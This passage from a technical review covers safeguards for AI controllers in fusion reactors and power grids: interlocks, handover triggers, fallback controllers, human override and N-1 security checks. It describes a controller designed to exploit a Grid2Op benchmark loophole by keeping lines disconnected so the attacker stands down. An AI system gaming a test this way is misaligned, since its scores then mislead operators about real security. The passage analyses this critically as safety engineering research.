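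This arrangement suits an AI controller well because the controller could help bring the plasma down gently during the countdown, but the pulse would be guaranteed to end even if the controller failed. The interlock also monitors a heartbeat, a regular signal that shows the plasma control system is still running. A missing heartbeat would reveal a frozen computer, but the heartbeat would stay normal if a network kept issuing harmful commands, so the interlock also has to measure the effects of those commands directly, for example through the coil currents.

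Engineers therefore have to set the filter's limit and the interlock's limit together. In the coil example, an unmodelled disturbance of 2 kA a second took the current 0.2 kA past the filter's limit. If both limits were 12.5 kA, that disturbance would trigger the interlock. Lowering the filter's limit to 12.2 kA would keep the current at or below 12.4 kA, so the interlock would act only if something worse went wrong.

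ITER's interlocks have also become more complicated. García Siguero's *Assessing NI FPGA-based platform with MXIe interface* describes the 2016 design as using pure logic to connect faults to responses. In 2021 the system took over the plasma protection functions, such as detecting disruptions, and parts of it now involve dynamic control, which makes it harder to verify. ITER still has to settle procedures for filling in the table of deadlines. Karkinsky and colleagues plan to base those procedures on hazard analyses, so the final protection against a bad command will still depend on specialists identifying the right faults and correctly estimating how long the machine can tolerate them.

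## Handing control back to conventional controllers and people

An interlock can end the pulse when an AI controller goes wrong, but often a conventional controller could take over and keep the plasma running. Designers have to decide in advance what should take control away from the AI controller and what should replace it. They need to make these decisions together, because a handover only helps if the replacement can still control the plasma when it takes over.

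### What takes control away

| Trigger | How the software detects it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Input outside the operating domain | It compares measurements with the conditions in which the model has worked | Familiar-looking conditions in which the model is wrong |
| High uncertainty | Several models disagree, or one reports a wide error range | Errors that all the models share |
| Failed sensor | A reading is missing, frozen, impossible or inconsistent with other sensors | A wrong but plausible reading |
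| Missed deadline | A timer runs out before the command arrives | A harmful command that arrives on time |
| Operator decision | Someone presses a button | Anything faster than a person |

A missed deadline is the easiest trigger to specify. The learned controller on TCV sends a command every 0.1 milliseconds, and in one test Degrave and colleagues stretched the plasma until its vertical instability grew at a rate of 150 per second. At that rate, a small displacement would grow by 1.5 per cent during one missed command, so the software could safely repeat the previous command. After ten missed commands it would be 16 per cent larger, and after a hundred, 4.5 times as large. A sensible rule might therefore tolerate a few missed commands and then switch controllers.

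The same calculation shows how early the other triggers have to act. Suppose the conventional controller can recover from a displacement of up to 3 centimetres, and detecting the problem and switching controllers take 5 milliseconds. The displacement roughly doubles in that time, so the trigger must act before it reaches 1.4 centimetres. If engineers wait until the AI component is clearly failing, the plasma may have moved too far for any controller to recover it.

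### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

The simplest test of the operating domain checks each input against a minimum and maximum, but it misses unusual combinations. Plasma current and density, for example, tend to rise together. Suppose their correlation in the training data is 0.9, and the plasma now has a density 1.5 standard deviations above average and a current 1.5 below. Each value is ordinary on its own, but a dense plasma with a low current is close to the density limit.

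A distance measure that accounts for correlations can catch this:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where x is the set of current measurements, μ their average in the training data and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how they vary together. Here d is 6.7. If density and current were both 1.5 standard deviations above average, d would be only 1.5. Engineers could set the threshold between the two.

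Another method is to train several networks on the same task and measure how much they disagree. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, used it to control the cooling of large buildings. Their software accepted an action only if

μ_c + ασ_c ≤ u,

where μ_c is the networks' average prediction for a quantity with a limit u, σ_c is the spread of their predictions, and α sets the degree of caution. Suppose the networks predict a water temperature of 7.5 °C with a spread of 0.3, and the limit is 8 °C. The action passes if α is 1 and fails if it is 2.

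A third method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs data similar to its training data well, so a large error suggests unfamiliar data. According to *Experiment-free disruption prediction for new devices enabled by synthetic diagnostic data augmentation* (2026), researchers have adapted this method to predict disruptions from the first pulse of a new tokamak.

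All three methods measure how unusual the data is, which is only loosely related to whether the AI component will fail. In tests on recorded TCV shutdowns, Wang and colleagues' model was accurate for most pulses but could be badly wrong in the worst 5 per cent. Those pulses came from the same machine as the training data, so a detector could have missed the errors. In one of their later experiments, a neutral beam failure and a tearing mode took the plasma away from the predicted conditions, but the shutdown still succeeded. A detector could have raised a needless alarm in that case.

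Disagreement between networks is a useful warning, but agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because networks trained on the same data can give the same wrong answer.

Sensor drift causes a different error. Luo and colleagues found that temperature sensors drifted out of calibration and that the readings jumped when somebody recalibrated them. A detector that kept adapting to recent data could classify the drift as normal and then flag the recalibration as a fault.

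Checking more often also produces more false alarms. A detector that checks every millisecond and is wrong once in 10,000 checks would raise a false alarm every 10 seconds on average. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce that number but delay necessary handovers.

On a new machine, nearly every plasma is unfamiliar at first. If ITER's operators used a strict detector trained on other tokamaks, it might hardly ever let the AI component act. Loosening the detector would remove much of the protection when the operators knew least about the machine.

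### What takes over

**Holding the last command** needs no further calculation and causes no sudden jump. It works for a brief interruption, or for equipment whose effects are slow. But a fixed command can't stabilise a plasma that is already moving towards the wall. The result also depends on what the command sets. Holding a target coil current keeps the current steady, while holding a coil voltage may let the current keep rising. Sending no new command, as PACMAN does after most errors, can have a similar effect if the equipment keeps its last setting.

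**A conventional controller** can respond to changes and is usually easier to analyse than a neural network. It may save the experiment as well as the machine. But it may be unable to control a plasma configuration that the AI component has created, such as TCV's two separate plasmas in one vessel. It may also depend on the sensor whose failure caused the handover, so a good fallback should work with fewer or more reliable measurements.

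Switching from the AI component to a conventional controller can itself disturb the plasma. A PID controller adds up past errors, and if it does this while another controller is controlling the plasma, the total may become large and meaningless. If the AI component is commanding 300 volts and the PID controller would command 100, the switch makes the voltage drop by 200 volts. Engineers can avoid this by continuously adjusting the stored total so that the PID controller's output matches the command in use.

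An AI component can prepare for a planned handover, but one that has just failed can't be relied on to do so. On TCV, the learned controller took over from conventional control 87 milliseconds into the pulse. Near the end of one test, it returned the plasma to the condition it was in at the takeover and lowered the current to 70,000 amperes for a safe shutdown.

**A planned shutdown** suits faults that make it unwise to continue but leave some time to act. It reduces the plasma's energy before control is lost. But it takes longer than switching controllers, and something still has to control the plasma during the shutdown.

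Emergency mitigation, such as ITER's frozen pellets, works even when no controller can hold the plasma, and it is the right choice when a disruption is unavoidable. Because it ends the pulse abruptly, stresses the machine and may not prevent runaway electrons, it is a poor response to a late command or a doubtful reading.

*Integrated real-time supervisory management for off-normal-event handling and feedback control* (Vu, Felici and colleagues, 2020) describes software on TCV that monitors unexpected events during a pulse and switches between normal, backup, shutdown and disruption-mitigation scenarios. The team used it to avoid disruptions in experiments near the density limit. This kind of supervisor could also monitor an AI component, as long as the supervisor doesn't rely on the component's own report that it is working.

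Designers also have to decide whether the AI component may regain control. On a machine with pulses of a few seconds, the simplest rule is to exclude it until people have studied what happened. On ITER, that rule could mean losing several minutes of an experiment because of one bad reading. If the AI is allowed back, its return would need stricter conditions than the original handover, as in the vertical-stability example.

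### Interface contracts

In *Robustness by Design*, a 2025 machine-learning workshop paper, Glukhov, Subbotin and Nurgaliev propose writing all these decisions down as formal rules between the parts of a control system, which they call interface contracts. They argue that fusion plants will need both physics-based and learned models. Physics-based models simplify the plasma but remain valid over a wider range, while learned models can capture complex behaviour but become unreliable where data is sparse.

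A contract has three main parts:

- **Domains of applicability** specify where each model may act. A learned model doesn't come with a clear boundary, so engineers have to impose one through permitted input ranges, uncertainty thresholds or tested levels of performance.
- **Fallback and handover** rules specify what happens at the boundary. Control normally passes from the learned model to the physics-based one, and finally to simple protective rules.
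- **Accountability** means recording which module was responsible for each action and under what conditions, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

Models may also have to supply an uncertainty estimate, a label showing which module produced a result, and a flag for unfamiliar data. A supervisor could then accept a learned estimate only if the flag is off.

The paper's example is a system that identifies whether the plasma is in the high-confinement mode (H-mode) or the ordinary low-confinement mode (L-mode). A learned classifier detects the transition from detailed temperature and pressure profiles. If the sensors degrade or the classifier's confidence falls below the agreed threshold, a physics-based model takes over and infers the mode from coarser but more reliable profiles. The physics-based model is less precise but works in a wider range of conditions.

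Glukhov and colleagues don't give a threshold for this handover, report an experiment, or explain what the controller should do if the two models disagree at the handover. If the classifier reports H-mode and the fallback reports L-mode, the controller might suddenly change the heating even though the plasma hasn't changed. A working contract would need a rule for this, perhaps to keep the heating steady until the fallback has given the same answer for a set time.

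The paper is an argument by three employees of Next Step Fusion, a Luxembourg company that develops plasma control software and so has a commercial interest. Two of them also worked on a learned magnetic controller for DIII-D. The paper's proposal is still a useful checklist because it requires engineers to name a fallback and a handover condition for every learned model. It doesn't show that engineers can accurately define the boundary of a model's domain, which is the hardest part.

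### Why turning a plasma off is hazardous

The last step in many fallback plans is a ramp-down, which gradually lowers the plasma current. In *New prediction model could improve the reliability of fusion power plants* (Chu, 2025), MIT News reports that ramp-downs have scraped and scarred the inside of some tokamaks. Most disruptions in a recent high-performance campaign on JET happened while operators were ending the pulse, according to Wang and colleagues. In one type of plasma, raising the current from 3 to 3.5 million amperes increased the share of disruptions from about 20 to 50 per cent.

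Several limits tighten at once as the current falls, and correcting one can make another worse. Density is one example. For a fixed number of particles, the density is proportional to 1/(a²κ), where a is the plasma's minor radius and κ its elongation. The Greenwald limit is proportional to I/a², where I is the plasma current. The ratio of density to limit is therefore proportional to

1/(κI).

The radius cancels out of the density ratio, so shrinking the plasma doesn't lower it. If the current halves, half the particles must leave to keep the ratio constant, and they leave slowly. Making the plasma rounder improves vertical stability, but reducing κ from 1.6 to 1.2 raises the density ratio by a third. Shrinking or rounding the plasma also lowers the edge safety factor.

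Reducing the heating also causes the plasma to drop out of H-mode at some point, which changes how fast it loses heat and particles. The timing of this drop is hard to predict with simulators.

### Planning the ramp-down on TCV

Wang and colleagues at MIT, the Swiss Plasma Center and Commonwealth Fusion Systems tried to find safer ramp-downs using a model that combines physics and neural networks. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which is building a tokamak called SPARC, paid for part of the work. The results appeared in *Nature Communications* in October 2025.

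The model calculates the plasma's stored energy W from an energy balance:

dW/dt = −W/τ + P_current − P_radiated + P_external.

The terms on the right are escaping heat, heating by the plasma current, radiated power, and heating from beams and microwaves. The confinement time τ measures how well the plasma holds its heat. The model starts with a standard type of formula for τ, and a network can adjust the result by up to 25 per cent either way. Other networks estimate the radiated power, the vertical growth rate and the heating by the current. A similar balance equation tracks the number of particles, and ordinary formulas give the Greenwald fraction and safety factor.

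The networks had less to learn because the equations already contain much of the physics. The team trained the model on 311 pulses and checked it on another 131. Only five pulses in the data came close to the experiment's high-performance conditions, and none of those five had a complete ramp-down. The model could simulate about 10,000 ramp-downs a second on one graphics processor.

The team then used reinforcement learning to choose how the plasma current, elongation, minor radius and beam power should change over time. The aim was to reduce the current to 40,000 amperes and the stored energy to 500 joules as quickly as possible. Wang and colleagues set both soft and hard limits, and the penalty for exceeding a hard limit was 50 times as large. The Greenwald fraction, for instance, had a soft limit of 0.8 and a hard limit of 1. The vertical growth rate had only a soft limit, and the plasma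 already exceeded it when the ramp-down began.

To make the plan robust, the team simulated it under many conditions at once. They varied the starting state, radiation, confinement and control errors, and started half the simulations in each confinement mode. They penalised the plan for a limit only if the chance of crossing it was more than 5 per cent. Requiring that no simulation cross a limit would probably have produced very slow plans, which carry their own risk.

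The finished plan was a fixed schedule, and no learned model issued commands during the experiment. The schedule is well suited as a fallback because it can't fail in the same way as a live AI controller. But it can't react to surprises, and it is designed for a plasma that starts close to the expected state, which may not be the case after an AI controller has mishandled it. The researchers suggest adjusting the schedule in real time or preparing a library of schedules.

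The standard ramp-down had disrupted at a current of about 80,000 amperes and an energy of about 4,000 joules. The team ran nine pulses with the new method, two of them to fix an old software problem. Once the training included errors in the gap to the inner wall, the next five pulses all ended at low current and energy. Retraining the model and the plan between experimental sessions took less than ten hours and made the ramp-downs faster.

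Two of those five pulses started at 170,000 amperes instead of 140,000, and the team had no ramp-down data for the higher current. One of the two was the pulse with the failed beam and the tearing mode. The results are encouraging for ITER and SPARC, whose operators plan to raise performance in steps, but they cover only one fairly small step.

The statistical evidence is weaker. The stored energy at the end was significantly lower than in earlier high-performance pulses, with or without the two repair pulses. The improvement in plasma current was significant only when those two were excluded (p = 0.024, against 0.12 with them). Wang and colleagues urge caution because the samples are small and a tokamak changes over time, for example as its wall gets cleaner or dirtier.

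Existing studies of shutdown plans for ITER and DEMO, a planned European power plant, found solutions that shrink the plasma considerably. On TCV, the plan that shrank the plasma less was more reliable, so those studies may need repeating with realistic control errors.

### Google's cooling system

Industrial cooling changes slowly enough for people to supervise an AI controller while it runs. In 2016, DeepMind and Google introduced software that recommended ways to save energy in data-centre cooling, and staff decided whether to follow the advice. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe how the software came to control the equipment directly. Operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, so they asked for the savings without the manual work.

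Every five minutes, the system collected data from thousands of sensors and predicted the effects of possible actions. It discarded low-confidence actions and checked the rest against limits the operators had set. The data centre's local control system then checked the chosen action against its own limits. If the AI system violated a safety limit, control passed smoothly and automatically to a neutral state. Operators could also switch to conventional rules at any time.

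Gamble and Gao say they deliberately kept the system within a narrow operating range as a safeguard, which reduced the possible energy savings. The savings rose from 12 to about 30 per cent in nine months. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), the earlier recommendations had saved around 40 per cent, though the two figures may not have the same baseline. Gamble and Gao don't report how often the fallback took over or how often operators intervened, so their account gives little evidence of how well the safeguards worked.

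Luo and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane, later tested a similar method at a university and at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. In trials of three months each, it used 9 and 13 per cent less energy than Trane's conventional controller. The two controllers ran on alternate days, so the fallback was in regular use, which makes it easier to trust than a backup that nobody has run for a year.

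The building managers could easily tell whether a particular situation was acceptable, but turning their knowledge into rules was difficult because they had never had to list every limit precisely. The final system had 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the measurements that would follow. Some combinations of limits left no permitted action, and the team had to work out with the managers which limits were necessary. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes falling back to the existing controller when no safe action remains.

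*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists two later projects: a system for cooling telecommunications sites by the Canadian telecoms company TELUS and the Vector Institute, a research organisation, and a 15,000-square-metre building in northern Europe where learned controllers took over the heating and cooling in 2020. The 2026 survey is more cautious, classing the Trane trials as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. It does not list Google's data-centre system as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning.

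### When human override is real

A person can override an AI component only if there is enough time to notice the problem, understand it and act, and then for the fallback to take effect. In a building or data centre, a bad setting may cause little harm for several minutes. In a tokamak, a person often has too little time to react at all. *A real-time disruption prediction and mitigation system for the EXL-50U spherical torus* (2026) describes a predictor on J-TEXT that closes the gas valve as soon as it forecasts a density-limit disruption. It gives an average warning of about 40 milliseconds, roughly a sixth of the time a person needs to react to a simple signal.

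During a fusion pulse, a stop button is therefore useful only against slower problems, such as a density that drifts upwards for several seconds. Longer pulses will give operators more chances to use it. Pressing it should start an automatic sequence, because nobody can bring down an unstable plasma by hand. For faster events, people have to rely on choices they made before the pulse, including whether the AI component may run.

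Even with enough time, people need a display that shows them something is wrong, the authority to stop an expensive experiment, and a fallback they trust. Google's operators gave up approving each action because it was too much work, and grid operators who approve AI advice may face the same pressure. Trainers could measure how often people switch the AI component off in time by adding unannounced faults to simulator sessions, like the wrong suggestions proposed earlier for testing grid operators.

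## Guardrails for AI in power-grid operation

Grid operators often have minutes to overrule an AI component, and they can calculate quite accurately what a proposed action will do. The equations for power flow through a network are well known, so operators can predict which line a switching action will overload without a learned model. But they also have to keep the grid safe against failures that haven't happened yet, which a check of its present condition doesn't cover.

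### Thermal, voltage and stability limits

A line's thermal limit depends on the temperature at which it sags too close to the ground or its metal starts to weaken. Engineers balance the heat that the line gains from its current and from the sun against the heat that it loses to the air:

I_max = √((q_lost − q_sun) / R),

where the two heat terms are in watts per metre at the highest permitted temperature and R is the resistance per metre. A traditional rating assumes a hot day with little wind. If a stronger wind doubled the net cooling, the same line could carry 41 per cent more current. A line takes several minutes to heat up, so engineers usually also set a higher emergency rating, which it may carry for perhaps 15 minutes.

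Operators typically keep voltage within 5 to 10 per cent of the design value, partly to protect customers' equipment. To find how much power a region can import before its voltage collapses, engineers simulate raising imports step by step until the power-flow equations have no solution. They then set the import limit some way below that point.

Stability limits keep generators turning in step with each other. The power through a line is approximately

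P = (V₁V₂ / X) sin δ,

where V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at its ends, X is its reactance (its opposition to alternating current) and δ is the phase angle between the ends. The most it can carry is V₁V₂/X. When one of two identical parallel lines trips, the reactance of the connection doubles and this maximum halves. Engineers simulate short circuits and look for the largest flow at which every generator stays in step afterwards. The result is often a limit in megawatts on the total flow through a group of lines, which can be well below their combined thermal ratings. A controller that sees only the loading of each line can't tell how close it is to such a limit.

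### Why the N-1 criterion matters

Suppose two identical parallel lines, each rated at 100 megawatts, carry 60 megawatts each. Both look safe at 60 per cent loading. If one trips, however, the other is overloaded at 120 megawatts. The grid therefore already violates the N-1 criterion, which is compulsory by law in North America and the EU. The criterion limits the pair to 100 megawatts in total, not 200.

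In a larger network, the lost flow divides among several paths. Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026), in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, give the standard estimate of the new flow on line ℓ after the loss of line e:

new flow = f_ℓ + L f_e,

where f_ℓ and f_e are the flows before the outage and L is the share of the lost flow that moves to line ℓ. For the isolated pair L is 1, so the new flow is 60 + 60 = 120 megawatts. If another route took 40 per cent of the lost flow, L would be 0.6 and the remaining line would carry 96 megawatts, which is within its rating.

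An AI component checked only against present line loading would accept the 60-megawatt state and might create it. For example, the two lines might carry 45 megawatts each while a third line with the same rating carries 95. A switching action that moves 30 megawatts from the third line to the pair would lower the highest loading from 95 to 65 per cent. This would score as a clear improvement under a reward based on line loading, but the loss of either line in the pair would now overload the other.

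Operators can fix the problem in advance by reducing the flow through the pair to 100 megawatts, which may mean paying a more expensive power station to run. They can also rely on the emergency rating. If each line may carry 125 megawatts for 15 minutes, the original state is acceptable as long as somebody can remove 20 megawatts within that time. This is cheaper, but if an AI component has to make the correction, it must work just after an outage, when the grid may look quite unlike its training data.

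Control rooms repeat these calculations all day. IT Brief UK's *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (2026) reports that new software at TenneT, which operates the Dutch high-voltage grid, made its standard security calculations at least ten times faster. The software is conventional, so some of the speed people hope to get from AI is available without AI.

### Forecasts, advice and action in 2026

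Most AI in grid operation still forecasts or advises. CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the international association of grid engineers, lists demand and generation forecasting, maintenance planning and decision support among the uses of AI. A forecast can lead to an N-1 violation even though the AI issues no command. If the AI predicts a flow of 95 megawatts through the pair of lines and the actual flow is 105, operators who trusted the forecast have no reason to act until measurements show the problem.

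Advice often concerns topology, which is how lines connect at substations. Changing it can relieve an overloaded line without any payment to a power station, but the number of possible combinations is enormous. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes TenneT's tool, which recommends switching actions for later the same day or the next day. That usually leaves time for a full conventional check before any switching. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* counts TenneT's tool among the first AI-based decision tools in transmission control rooms and says that these tools still only assist operators.

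RTE, the French transmission operator, takes a similar approach. Marot's *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* describes RTE projects to build assistants for highly trained operators. RTE is also working with the consultancy Artelys on AIRGo, which is meant to bring AI-assisted operation closer to control rooms and test it on real data, according to the AI-on-Demand Platform. The European project AI4REALNET (2026) states that humans remain accountable while AI supplies recommendations. According to Enlit's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*, the project has released an assistant called AINETUS, whose interface lets operators assess the grid's condition and the AI's advice together.

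Britain's system operator, NESO, expects topology tools to become a daily part of its work. Its *Network Topology Optimisation* explains that manual methods get harder once operators combine two or three switching actions, and that the grid has thermal, voltage and stability constraints. A tool that checked only thermal limits would therefore leave operators to check voltage and stability themselves. NESO's *The Volta programme* describes a programme with Alphabet's Tapestry project to bring AI into decisions about which power stations should run.

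Other tools help operators understand what is happening. The US research institute EPRI (2026) has a language model that explains control-room alarms, more briefly for experts than for novices. Its 2026 version also suggests basic actions, which brings it closer to the safety decisions that CISA says language models should almost certainly not make. In *Control Room of the Future*, Choi presents a similar alarm tool from a US national laboratory that runs on the operator's own computers. According to VDE (2026), the German assistant GridCompanion also runs on the operator's own computers and supports analysis without intervening in the grid.

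Switzerland's grid operator, Swissgrid, uses AI to buy control energy without human approval. Control energy is a short-notice increase or decrease in generation or consumption, which is needed because supply and demand never match the schedule exactly. Swissgrid (2026) describes an "Optimizer Autopilot" that decides how much to buy, picks the cheapest offers and activates them. Operators check the results regularly. At first the software only made recommendations, but staff hardly used it, partly because it took too much time, and Swissgrid brought in interns to help them use it more. Swissgrid then automated the process and put it into operation between January and May 2025.

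Google's data centres also moved from advice to automatic control, because following the advice was too much work. Swissgrid gives no figures on the autopilot's errors and doesn't describe its limits or its fallback. Balancing is probably a fairly low-risk task to automate first, because automatic reserves correct small frequency errors within seconds and a poor choice of offers mainly costs money, whereas a wrong switching action can start a cascading failure.

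### The Grid2Op simulator

Researchers mostly test grid controllers in Grid2Op, an open simulator developed by RTE and used in a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. At each step, the controller receives the state of a simulated grid and may switch lines, rearrange the connections at a substation, change generator output or use storage. The simulator then calculates the new power flows.

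Krame Kadurha and colleagues entered the 2026 competition. Its grid has 118 buses (the points where lines, generators and customers connect), 186 lines and 62 generators. Each test simulates a week in five-minute steps. A line trips if it stays overloaded for more than three steps in a row, or immediately if its loading exceeds 200 per cent. A simulated attacker also disconnects lines without warning. The test ends early if the power-flow equations have no solution or the generators can't balance demand within their limits.

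The scoring rewards survival, low operating cost and the use of renewable energy, but it has no separate penalty for violating the N-1 criterion. A controller that leaves the grid in the 60-megawatt state loses no points unless the attacker hits one of those two lines, so a good score doesn't show that the grid was secure throughout.

The benchmark also has a loophole, because the attacker cancels an attack if any line it may target in that region is already out of service. Krame Kadurha and colleagues therefore programmed their controller to keep one such line disconnected in each of the three regions when the grid was not too heavily loaded. This cut the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62 over 764 test weeks. Disconnecting lines would not prevent a storm, and it would leave the grid with fewer lines to withstand one. The researchers acknowledge that the trick depends on the benchmark's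 rule and that a more flexible attacker could exploit the lost redundancy. The trick accounts for only part of their success, as the controller completed 706 of the 764 weeks with it and 679 without it.

### A safety filter and its claim of an invariant

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tests a safety filter in the Grid2Op simulator. The filter simulates each proposed action one step ahead and rejects it if any line would exceed a set loading. Malik describes safety as a "runtime invariant", a condition that holds at every step however bad the learned policy is.

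The policies trained on a small 14-bus grid, and each test then forced a line outage. They also ran on a larger grid without retraining. In the hierarchical versions, an upper level chooses a goal and a lower level carries it out.

| Test | Controller | Average steps survived, out of 200 | Average peak line loading | Rejected actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, forced outage | Plain policy | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
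| | Filtered | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| | Hierarchical and filtered | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large grid | Plain policy | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| | Filter only | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| | Hierarchical, no filter | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| | Hierarchical and filtered | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

The filter seems to help a great deal on the small grid, but the results contradict the claim of an invariant. If every line had stayed within its limit at every step, no run could have peaked above 1, but the filtered policy's average peak was 1.14.

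This can happen because the filter controls only the policy's actions, so it can't prevent an overload caused by an outage or rising demand. According to the paper's appendix, the filter replaces a rejected action with no action, and the described procedure doesn't check whether doing nothing is safe. If an outage leaves a line at 130 per cent of its rating and the policy proposes an action that would lower the load to 110 per cent, the filter rejects it because 110 is above its limit of 98, and the line stays at 130. The main text describes a different procedure, in which the filter looks for the nearest safe alternative.

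The filter also checks only one step ahead. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) describes the general problem that a state can be safe now and still lead to a violation later. A real invariant would require the filter to keep a safe continuation available, as a predictive safety filter does. Malik's filter also checks only the predicted loading of the lines in service, so it would accept the two lines at 60 megawatts.

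On the large grid, every version survived all 200 steps, and the plain policy's average peak (0.88) was almost the same as the full system's (0.87). Malik nevertheless writes that plain policies overload lines or end early on both grids under stress. The hierarchical policy without a filter had the highest peak, so hierarchy alone didn't help either.

The full system's result on the small grid is better, but the reason is unclear. According to the appendix, the controller could only do nothing or open one line. After an outage, opening another line usually weakens the grid further, so the best policy may be to do very little. The full system had only one rejected action in every four runs, which is consistent with a controller that mostly did nothing. Malik doesn't report how a controller that never acts would have performed, though this would be easy to test. There were also only twenty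 runs. None failed, but at 95 per cent confidence the failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent.

The preprint has one author and looks unfinished. Its figures still have notes beside them to replace them with the real charts. It lists 59 lines for the large grid in one place and 118 buses in another, although connecting 118 buses takes at least 117 lines. The full system's rejections on that grid are 10.0 per run in one table and 12.4 in another. The experiment illustrates how such a filter works, but its numbers aren't reliable enough for a grid operator to use.

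### Simulating several actions before choosing one

The controller by Krame Kadurha and colleagues also simulates actions before it takes them, and they tested it much more thoroughly. It uses conventional optimisation and a library of switching actions to propose candidates. It then simulates each candidate, and the option of doing nothing, over the next ten minutes and compares their costs, with large penalties for overloaded lines. It can therefore correctly choose an action that brings a line from 130 down to 110 per cent.

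If a line is overloaded and the chosen action would not keep the grid running for 40 minutes, a further check looks for an action that would keep it running longer. Without this check, the controller completed 688 of the 764 weeks instead of 706. Another component looks for planned outages in the next hour and prepares the grid for them if necessary. Without it, the controller completed 689 weeks. Both differences are statistically significant and support looking more than one step ahead.

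A comparison with an existing optimiser suggests how much the simulated check matters. On its own, the optimiser completed 70 weeks, while a controller that did nothing completed 152. Most of the optimiser's failures came from requests that the generators couldn't meet. But it was useful as one source of proposals inside the larger controller, where removing it reduced the total number of completed weeks to 631, a larger drop than removing any other component the researchers tested.

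Krame Kadurha and colleagues also tried learned components for proposing actions, ranking them and choosing them directly. None gave a detectable benefit, and the network that chose actions directly did worse after training than before. They limit this finding to the models they tried. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) uses a learned estimate of overload risk to pick out a few promising actions. This saves computing time, but specialised methods still did better on its 118-bus grid. A learned estimate is well suited to narrowing the choice of actions, as long as a full simulation checks the controller's final choice.

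In the competition's final test, the conventional controller completed 189 of 208 weeks. It made 99 per cent of its decisions in less than 0.77 seconds and the slowest in 10.2 seconds, which is fast enough for five-minute steps. Its 19 failures amount to about one every 11 weeks. The attacks make the benchmark harsher than normal operation, so this rate doesn't predict how often it would fail on a real grid, but no operator could accept a rate close to it. The simulations leave out unannounced outages, so the controller doesn't check the N-1 criterion in full.

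### Checking the N-1 criterion fast enough

A full check requires a separate power-flow calculation for each possible outage. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) reports that one calculation on a 300-bus grid takes about 12 milliseconds, and checking the grid's roughly 268 relevant outages takes about 3 seconds. That is fast enough for one proposed action, but a controller comparing 100 actions would need more than five minutes on a single processor.

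Operators therefore use the quick estimate from the two-line example to rank outages, and run the full calculation only for those that look dangerous. The estimate ignores losses and voltage changes, which matter more on a heavily loaded grid. An AI controller makes these omissions more serious if it pushes the grid into conditions that operators have rarely seen.

Manoharan, who works at EPRI, proposes checking the estimate against a random sample. The method works on the output of any controller:

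1. Rank all outages by the quick estimate.
2. Run the full calculation on a random sample of them.
3. Use the sample to find how far down the ranking outages are safe enough to skip.
4. Run the full calculation on every outage above that point.

The sample supports a statistical guarantee. If 15 per cent of the skipped outages would overload a line, 15 random picks would miss all of them with a probability of 0.85¹⁵, or about 9 per cent. A sample of 15 with no overloads is therefore enough to state with 90 per cent confidence that the rate is below 15 per cent. Manoharan's procedure needs a somewhat larger sample because it also chooses the sample size from the data. A poor quick estimate makes the method run more full calculations but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

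He compared several methods on a model of the European grid with 1,354 buses, under heavy stress and with a permitted violation rate of 15 per cent:

| Method | Skipped outages that would overload a line | Share of outages calculated in full |
|---|---|---|
| Quick estimate | 33.5% | 1% |
| Quick estimate with a 10% margin | 33.6% | 1% |
| Threshold from past data | 67.1% | almost none |
| Full calculation for the worst-ranked outages | 6.8% | 47% |
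| Random sample and threshold | 1.1% | 47% |

Adding a margin to the quick estimate did not help, because the estimate was wrong with high confidence about many of the outages. The fourth method did reasonably well, but an operator using it could not have known how many outages to check.

Manoharan also tested a controller that itself changed the operating conditions. On the 300-bus grid, a conventional optimiser that minimised the cost of generation without regard to N-1 raised the share of dangerous outages from 30 to 61 per cent. A threshold based on the previous operating conditions then let through 16.6 per cent, just above the permitted rate. The sampling method let through 4.3 per cent, but it had to calculate 84 per cent of the outages in full. Nobody has yet tested the method with a trained AI controller.

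A permitted rate of 15 per cent is far looser than the N-1 criterion, which permits no violations. Tightening the rate removes most of the savings. Showing that fewer than 1 per cent of skipped outages are dangerous requires a sample of about 230 outages with no dangerous ones, which is most of the 268 on the 300-bus grid. At the 1 per cent limit, the method saved nothing on the two smaller grids and 24 per cent on the largest. The method also covers only thermal limits. It could still help discard bad proposals quickly, because under a strict N-1 rule a single dangerous outage in the sample is enough to reject an action. The operator would then run the full check on the action that survived.

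### Proofs about power-flow networks

Researchers can prove limits on the output of some neural networks in advance. The usual example is optimal power flow, the problem of finding the cheapest generator settings that meet demand within all the grid's limits. A network can learn to imitate the slow software that solves this problem. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020), Venzke, Qu and colleagues gave the first provable worst-case guarantees for such networks. The guaranteed worst case was up to about ten times as bad as the worst case found by ordinary testing.

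The proof works by calculating what the network could output for a whole range of inputs at once. Take an invented network that sets a generator's voltage v, as a fraction of its design value, from the demand x:

v = 1 + 0.4 max(0, x − 0.7) − 0.4 max(0, x − 0.8).

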